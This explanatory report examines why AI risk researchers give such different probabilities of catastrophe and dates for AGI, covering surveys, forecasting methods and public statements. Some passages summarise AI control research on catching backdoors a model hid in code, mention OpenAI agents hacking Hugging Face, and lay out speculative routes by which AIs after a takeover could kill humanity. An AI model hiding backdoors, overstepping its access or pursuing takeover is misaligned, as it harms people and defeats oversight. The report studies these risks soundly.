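# Why AI risk researchers disagree about the size and timing of AI risk, and how far they have debated it directly

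## Who makes these estimates, and what exactly do they estimate?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Discussion of this risk centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The main worry is that companies will build such systems before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and that misaligned systems will then take power from people and keep it.

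Researchers who have worked on AI risk for years give probabilities of an AI catastrophe that range from a fraction of one percent to above 90 percent, and their predicted dates for AGI are decades apart. The informal name for such a probability is "p(doom)". The term can mislead, because two people can each quote a p(doom) while thinking of different events and deadlines.

### Groups that study AI alone

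The oldest of the groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under another name, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a serious problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. Much of this work was mathematical. Around 2020 its leaders lost confidence that their own research or the field's would produce results in time, and since 2023 MIRI has put much of its effort into addressing the public and governments. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In autumn 2026 MIRI was issuing policy memos and running a new AI news channel, AI StopWatch.

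Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, works much more closely with existing systems. It started in about 2019 and grew in 2021, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. It is best known for its work on "AI control", which looks for safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its developers. In one early experiment, the researchers used the language model GPT-4 as a stand-in for a deceptive system and tested ways to catch the backdoors it hid in computer code. Redwood Research advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In August 2026, its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two staff members of the research organisation METR published an investigation into a hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

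The AI Futures Project forecasts by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories of how the next few years might go. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in mid-2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*), and the encyclopedia article *AI Futures Project* dates the group's founding to October 2024. The group became well known for its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. It has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In a July 2026 interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described *Plan A* as a proposal and not a prediction, so only *AI 2027* is evidence of what the group expects.

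Forethought, which Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar launched in 2025, describes its subject as "AI macrostrategy": how society should handle a possibly rapid passage to superintelligence. The method is mostly conceptual argument and economic modelling. Its questions go well beyond misaligned AI, and Forethought's *About us* mentions new bioweapons, automated militaries and the rights of digital minds, but AI is the common cause in all of them. The group was still publishing in June 2026. (The Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill also founded and which closed in 2024, was a separate body.)

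Another group works on safety teams inside the companies that build the systems. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Anthropic in 2021 by Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI. Google DeepMind has comparable teams. Their staff test models before release and study how to align and monitor them. They can see systems that outsiders cannot, but their employers have a commercial stake in what they conclude. A probability of catastrophe given by someone at one of these companies is usually that employee's personal view rather than the company's finding.

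### Groups that study several hazards

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. Its philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists studied subjects including AI, engineered pandemics, the natural background rate of human extinction and the search for extraterrestrial life. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and some early surveys of AI researchers came out of the institute. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, but much of the field's vocabulary still comes from its books and papers.

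Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. CSER is an interdisciplinary centre that covers biological and environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. It has been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023, and S. M. Amadae is its director as of 2026.

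The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. It kept the methods of risk analysis, such as breaking a catastrophe into the steps that lead to it and assessing each one. GCRI finished 2024 with the smallest team in its history, and Barrett had by then moved to a government job. Baum has continued to publish on nuclear war, climate change, democracy and AI. Baum (2026) finds an imminent takeover by large language models unlikely but sees "some worrying uncertainty".

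The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced itself in late 2022, with the psychologist Philip Tetlock among its leaders, and is still active. Unlike all the others, it has no institutional view to defend. It recruits specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and collects their probabilities for AI, nuclear and biological catastrophes. It also studies what happens when the two groups argue with each other.

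These groups are connected through staff and funding. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, worked at MIRI before joining Redwood. Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, was an early investor in Anthropic and makes most of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also a main funder of the AI Futures Project. When several of these groups give similar numbers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

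### What has to match before two numbers can be compared

Four things have to match: the outcome, the deadline, the condition, and whether the answer allows for future safety work.

"Doom" can refer to several different outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes, might leave most people alive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any takeover that permanently deprives humanity of control. A person could also count a permanent human dictatorship served by obedient AI, even though that involves no AI takeover. GCRI uses a still wider category, global catastrophic risk. In the summary of a talk Baum gave at CSER, GCRI defines this as the risk of events large enough "to significantly harm or even destroy human civilization". A nuclear war that killed a billion people would qualify, though humanity might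 recover from it.

Respondents can interpret even a carefully worded question differently. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders of existential risk work asked 59 of them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One respondent put extinction below 10 percent and thought disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human was gone. The question also did not mention AI as the cause, and one respondent attributed most of the extinction risk to indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

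Estimates of risk depend on their deadlines because risk accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe were one percent every year. The total would be about 10 percent over ten years and about 52 percent by 2100, so two people who held the same belief would seem to disagree if one quoted the ten-year figure and the other the end-of-century figure. Forecasters do not expect the yearly risk from AI to be constant. Most tie the danger to the arrival of particular systems, which makes the choice of deadline matter even more. A person's estimate will be tiny for a date just before they expect AGI and may be large for a date a decade later.

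Conditions are where readers most often go wrong. MIRI calls human extinction the "default outcome" of building superintelligence with alignment unsolved. That is a claim about what happens *if* somebody builds it. To turn it into a plain forecast one needs a further number:

P(catastrophe by a date) ≈ P(superintelligence by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given superintelligence)

The formula leaves out catastrophes that weaker AI might cause. Two people might both put the last term at 90 percent. If one gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving by the date and the other gives it 80 percent, their forecasts are 18 and 72 percent. These forecasts differ only because the two people have different timelines, meaning they expect superintelligence at different times.

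Greenblatt once tried to clear up this kind of confusion in public. He understood Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, to think that the chance of misaligned AGI killing everyone by 2032 was around one in a million, and he asked why. Achiam might expect no AGI by then, or AGI but nothing much smarter. He might think that misalignment would cause trouble without leading to takeover, or that a takeover would leave survivors. Any of these could explain the low number, but they have different implications for what to do. Greenblatt then asked for the probability of a *violent* AI takeover given AGI by 2032. That estimate doesn't depend on how likely AGI is by 2032 or on whether a takeover would kill everyone.

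The assumption people most often leave unstated is about future safety work. A "default" is what happens if the world carries on as it is. A forecast of what will happen also has to include the chance that governments halt development or that researchers solve alignment in time. *The Precipice* is unusually explicit about this. Its estimates allow for humanity coming to take the risks seriously, and Ord wrote that assuming business as usual would have made them substantially higher. MIRI describes what happens under business as usual, as one would expect from an organisation trying to change the outcome. Someone could accept everything MIRI says about that case and still put the overall probability of extinction well below one half, because they expect frightened governments to step in.

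### One view, several headline numbers

In 2026 a reader asked Shlegeris online for his unconditional probability of human extinction within ten years. Shlegeris instead gave his probability of AI takeover within ten years, about 35 percent. He said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying the two estimates gives about a 9 percent chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction (0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09).

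So the same view can appear in a headline as a 35 percent risk of takeover or a 9 percent risk of extinction. Greenblatt also expects about half of living people to die, on average, if AI takes over, which implies that a typical person alive today has a roughly 17 percent risk of dying that way. The three figures are equally fair summaries, but Shlegeris would count as a moderate in a survey about extinction and not in one about takeover.

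The 9 percent is the chance that a takeover happens in the next decade and causes extinction within 300 years of the takeover, the period Greenblatt uses. The reader had asked about the chance of extinction by takeover within the decade. That chance must be lower, but neither man has said by how much.

Greenblatt gets his 25 percent by adding the probabilities of three routes to extinction. The largest, at about 15 percent, is industrial expansion. AIs with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would build until the Earth became uninhabitable, killing everyone as a by-product. But Greenblatt estimates that sparing humanity would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough. He thinks such a preference is about 85 percent likely,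 either because the AIs care a little themselves or because some other party gives them an incentive. He then allows for ways the preference could fail to save people, for instance if rival AIs are racing one another and cannot coordinate. The seizure of power itself adds about 5 percent, since killing people may make it easier, and AIs that actively want humans dead add about 4 percent.

Critics questioned whether the AIs would care even slightly about humans. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, arguing that training good enough to instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover in the first place. Another objected in the replies that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, and that an agent that valued the Earth slightly, but valued what it could do with a galaxy far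 more, would always take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up that small share. He argued that people have this willingness, since even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critic doubted that human motives of this kind are a good guide to systems that learn by trial and reward.

Nobody has evidence that could settle how often takeover would lead to extinction, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. But the answer greatly affects the extinction estimate. If extinction followed 90 percent of takeovers, the same 35 percent chance of takeover would mean a 32 percent chance of extinction instead of 9 percent. Greenblatt doubts that this should make much difference to what people do, since humans lose control of the future in either case. On that view,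 takeover estimates are the ones to compare across researchers, because extinction estimates also depend on a guess about the goals of the AIs that took over.

### What counts as a debate

Many of these people know one another, cite one another and attend the same meetings, which makes it hard to tell whether two groups have debated a point directly. One workable test is whether there has been a direct published exchange, meaning a public text or transcript in which people from two groups answer each other's stated arguments. MIRI's dialogues with other alignment researchers, which it published in 2021 and 2022, easily meet this test. Baum's talk at CSER does not, because hosting a talk is not the same as answering its arguments. A critical book review does not meet the test until its target replies. The lively thread under Greenblatt's notes also fails, because the critics there wrote as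 individual readers.

The test requires publication, so it will miss some discussions. Researchers who live in the same city and know each other socially settle some questions in private conversation, and no outsider can check what they settled or why.

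## How far apart are the probability estimates, and how reliable are they?

In February 2026, people at the Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 published answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. The median was 25 percent, and the mean was higher, at 34 percent, because nine people gave 70 percent or more. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines account for only about 6 percent of the variation in the risk answers.

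In an older survey, answers varied widely by employer. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and two other organisations, or who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Neither question specified a time frame. The 44 people who replied gave median answers of 20 percent for too little research and 30 percent for misaligned systems. On misaligned systems, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80 percent, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21 percent.

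Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like his question about research. Only 11 of the 19 researchers he could count (58 percent) did so, and he acknowledged that this cast doubt on his prediction.

Another survey from about the same time, with 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations, found a median of 10 percent and a mean of 23 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Bensinger's question about misaligned systems had a higher mean, 40 percent, even though the other survey's question also covered deliberate misuse and so should have drawn higher answers. MIRI staff made up a larger share of Bensinger's sample, but removing their five answers lowers his mean only to about 35 percent. Bensinger suspected the answer format, because the other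 survey offered a list of options, with fourteen below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. Nobody has established how much of the gap this explains.

### Machine-learning researchers and public figures

AI researchers who do not specialise in safety mostly give lower numbers. The best-known evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which in autumn 2023 surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. Their median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About two-thirds of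 the sample thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey series at the research organisation AI Impacts, ran another wave in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she posted in October 2025, still described the results as "coming soon". Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent from what he calls a survey of December 2024. These could well be the 2023 answers, because AI Impacts published a reanalysis of them that month.

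Public figures' estimates span almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent, his colleague Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent, Yudkowsky at above 95 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent, but warns that these people mean different things by doom. It lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 percent. A person can honestly hold two such estimates, one based on their own reasoning alone and another that allows for disagreement among well-informed colleagues, but a list that gives one estimate per person can't show the difference.

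### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him in a post and gave an estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Hubinger was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic, and he later added that the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

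A BBC presenter put Hubinger's claim to Hinton the next day. Hinton replied that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), he also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 percent. He said he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less.

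Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in the same week. His statement, which Raj quotes at length in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, contains no probability of catastrophe. He gave a probability in a series of lectures in November, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) present in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

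| Who and when | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | Rapid acceleration in AI capabilities is part of the risk | "Meaningful risk" |
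| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

Christiano's 50 percent, which looks like the most alarming entry, applies to a race he hopes the world will avoid. His outcome is also broader than Hubinger's. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* quotes him as writing that "most people could die" after a permanent loss of control, which is not the same as extinction. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) relays Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government arriving within a year, if nobody slows down. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Multiplying it by 50 percent would not give the chance of a takeover within the year, because the 50 percent has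 no deadline and also covers worlds where superintelligence comes later.

News reports soon blurred these distinctions. Shendruk restated Hubinger's ten-year period as "by 2030", and the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* said "this decade". Both probably combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. If the yearly risk were constant, 10 percent over ten years would mean only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Ifeng attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, counted Christiano among those backing a warning of extinction, though Christiano's statement was about loss of control.

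Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger gives extinction by 2036 a 10 percent chance, so he must give at least 10 percent to a tenth of humanity dying by 2050, more than double the project's figure. No forecaster, human or AI, has a track record with disasters on this scale. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are also well below Hubinger. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that their mean forecast in March 2026 for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 points. Superforecasters have given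 even lower figures.

### Who answered the question

A survey's result depends heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows this with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. People at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began, against 16.2 percent among the AI researchers in the original survey. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, but the main reason is probably that people who attend such an event are already worried. Volunteers for a forecasting exercise on AI progress in 2025 also tended to be worried. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

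The summit is a clear case of this selection. Few people would make a career of existential risk if they thought it negligible, so probably few attendees answered 1 percent. The published figures also leave out anyone who did not agree to share their answers, and critics complained that several schools of thought were missing from the meeting. The 25 percent median describes what people in this line of work believe, but it is weak evidence of what a neutral group would conclude after studying the same arguments.

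AI Impacts tried to avoid the problem by writing to everyone it could reach who had published in its chosen venues, about 20,000 people, with an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Fifteen percent took part. Some of those who did not take part objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many were written from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubted most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most unsolicited email. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard.

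Grace's best answer to the charge of bias is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. Concern about extinction cannot have drawn them to the survey. Only about 10 percent of all respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so few of them can have been safety specialists. Grace also calculated a worst case for dropouts, in which the least worried 5 percent quit before the end and another 5 percent skipped the question. The median would still be 5 percent.

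That calculation covers only people who started the survey. Grace has indirect evidence about the 85 percent who never took part, some of which suggests the true figure might be higher. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher risk estimates when they did. On balance, the 5 percent median probably doesn't just reflect the views of a worried minority.

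Survey estimates may still reflect little knowledge of the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports another survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had seen little of the core ideas of AI safety. So readers have to choose between estimates from people who know the arguments well, most of whom took up the subject because it worried them, and estimates from a broader group that has mostly not studied it.

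### How the question was put

Grace's team gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question to measure the effect of wording, which was large for dates. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. They had told only the group asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and had first made the group asked about occupations think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

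The estimates also depended on how the question was asked. Answers from respondents who had to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away. Answers from those who had to give the chance for fixed years put it 34 years away.

The answers about catastrophe varied less. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances was 5 percent, both at any time and within 100 years. It rose to 10 percent when the question named humans' inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. That is strange, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The estimate was probably higher because a named cause makes a catastrophe easier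 to imagine.

People may also say "5 percent" when they just mean "unlikely". FRI tested this on members of the public in a study published in 2023. When people gave percentages, their median for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5 percent. When FRI asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers might shift much less. But the experiment is a reason to be cautious about any survey where the typical answer is a small round percentage.

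Even specialists in forecasting can misread the answers they collect. In November 2025, FRI announced the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked the experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each one as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented the answers as probabilities. It reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and write prize-worthy novels.

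A predicted share of votes is not a probability. If one expert is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow", and another is 99 percent sure, both will answer 30. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win.

Readers pointed this out. One of the report's authors at first defended the probabilities, arguing that researchers use people's predictions of each other's judgements to settle questions that have no objective answer. By early December FRI had changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The question was about the speed of progress, not catastrophe, but anyone who had put the 23 percent into a risk calculation would have been using a probability that no expert had given.

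### Should anyone act on these numbers?

Some critics think no improvement in surveys would make these estimates fit for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could accept, and that a probability can't justify anything unless something supports it. They identify three possible kinds of support.

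A probability estimate can be based on past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but none of these provides evidence about whether superintelligence is possible or whether people could control it. An estimate can also be based on a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids this way because an impact is a purely physical event, but nobody has a comparable theory of how societies and future AI systems will behave. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not treat a guess as evidence just because it is expressed as a percentage.

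Track records are little help in judging estimates of extinction risk. No one could check the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would be almost no evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent. If humanity still exists in 2036, that outcome will favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the second gave it a 99 percent chance and the first gave it 90 percent.

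Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they wrote that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan even advises FRI on LEAP.

Others objected to Hubinger's figure within days. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complained that the public takes "10%" from a head of alignment science as an expert finding, when no field has a record of predicting such events. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND as saying that these predictions are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that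 nobody can test.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* compares AI risk to a worry from 1942, when physicists working towards the atomic bomb thought an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. This is a good way to treat a frightening possibility, but AI researchers have no comparable equations to work with, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about theory. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* more modestly recommends examining each route to catastrophe and the assumptions behind it before attaching any number.

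Those who defend the estimates mostly agree that they are guesses. Grace writes in the *FAQ* that people should treat her survey's results as rough, and that they are often more useful as a reason for closer study than as figures to act on. She argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides to rush or regulate a technology is betting on the size of the benefits and harms whether or not it writes its estimates down. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the 2024 essay, made a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that some restrictive policies were likely to *increase* existential risk. The reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

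Stating a number also makes disagreement visible. Tetlock found that many experts protect themselves with vague language. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent and someone who thinks it is 40 percent could both agree with Christiano that there is a "meaningful risk" without discovering how far apart they are. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at Metaculus added that probabilities let people check who has been right about AI progress. That is true of forecasts about the next few years, but people can't check estimates of extinction risk in the same way.

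Some decisions need more precise risk estimates than others. A government that would adopt a safety rule if the risk were above 1 percent would do the same thing at 2 percent as at 17, as one of Hanania's readers argued, so it would gain nothing from settling which is right. But LeCun's figure is below 1 percent and Hubinger's is above it. For choices like this one, the government can't dismiss the estimates as equally unreliable, because it has to act as if one side is nearer the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. That works for measures that impose little burden, such as better security at AI companies. It helps much less with a proposal to halt the development of superintelligence, which is hard to justify unless the risk is substantial.

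The Automatic AI Risks Outlook is one attempt to make such forecasts easier to check. Besides mass death, its AI forecasters predict losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people will be able to count. Forecasters who repeatedly predict too many or too few of these smaller accidents would lose some credibility about larger disasters. We would learn least from this method about a takeover by an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win, because there might be no smaller accidents first.

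## Why do researchers expect advanced AI at such different dates?

Dates for AGI are easier to check than extinction estimates, because anyone can compare the trends behind the dates with what actually happens. Yet people who follow the same trends have given median dates about twenty years apart.

### The dates, and what each group means by AGI

Respondents to the February 2026 summit survey gave dates for AGI as well as estimates of risk. FRI put a similar question to its LEAP panel in April and May, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland at the AI Futures Project have been giving dates for years, and the group lists them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

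| Forecasters | What counts as AGI | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Summit respondents, February 2026 | AI that could fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
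| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 (in April 2025), 2030 (in November 2025) |
| Lifland | Same as Kokotajlo | 2031 (in April 2025), 2035 (in November 2025) |

The LEAP dates understate the gap because they assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave that only an 80 percent chance, so an overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put the conditional chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, which implies 62.5 percent by about 2057. That is about 24 years later than the summit's forecast, rather than 17.

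Most of this gap probably comes from how people reasoned and from who answered, since those who think AGI is far away were less likely to be at the summit. Different definitions of AGI can't account for it. The summit's organisers counted physical jobs such as construction and hairdressing, so their AGI needs capable robots, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The LEAP question left out physical work, which should have led to earlier dates. It also required good performance in *every* non-physical occupation, and a majority of the panel had to agree, but these requirements seem unlikely to add decades. Kokotajlo set the highest standard, top experts rather than good professionals, and gave the earliest dates.

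Individual forecasters have also changed their forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project estimates that Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he put about a 50 percent chance on passing the "point of no return" by 2030, and at the end of 2022, after he had joined OpenAI, his median for AGI was 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, and he moved it to 2050 the next year after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

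The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has caused some confusion about these dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained in a note that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AGI to arrive when they published, and that their medians were later. A forecaster who thinks AGI may come soon but could also take many decades will have a median well after the most likely year. In early 2026 several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a newer median and so overstated how much later the forecast had become.

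### From a trend to a date

Forecasters often build a timeline by finding a measured trend, deciding what level would amount to AGI or a step towards it, and working out when the trend will reach that level. They then make the date earlier if they expect AI to speed up its own development, or later if they expect something to delay it.

The trend that forecasters use most is the "time horizon" measured by METR. METR gives AI systems a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long a human expert needs for each. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, then

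months to the threshold = log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon) × months per doubling

In May 2026, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to double 5.75 times to reach it. That would take 23 months if it doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from April, when Anthropic announced the model, the horizon would reach the threshold in March 2028 at the faster rate and August 2029 at the slower one.

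The data support both rates. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days (six and a half months) over the whole period it had measured, and about 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023. These figures are for horizons at 50 percent success, but the 80 percent trend is very similar, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. So forecasters have to decide whether the faster recent rate will last or is temporary.

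The starting point is now out of date, and a replacement is hard to find. As of October 2026, Metavert found no published horizon for several newer models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The forecaster Benjamin Todd had predicted an 80 percent horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. If the horizon is six hours in December, a working month is 4.8 doublings away, and the dates become mid-2028 and autumn 2029. If horizons had doubled every four months since April, the December figure would be about 12 hours and the earlier date would still be March 2028. If the starting point is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time.

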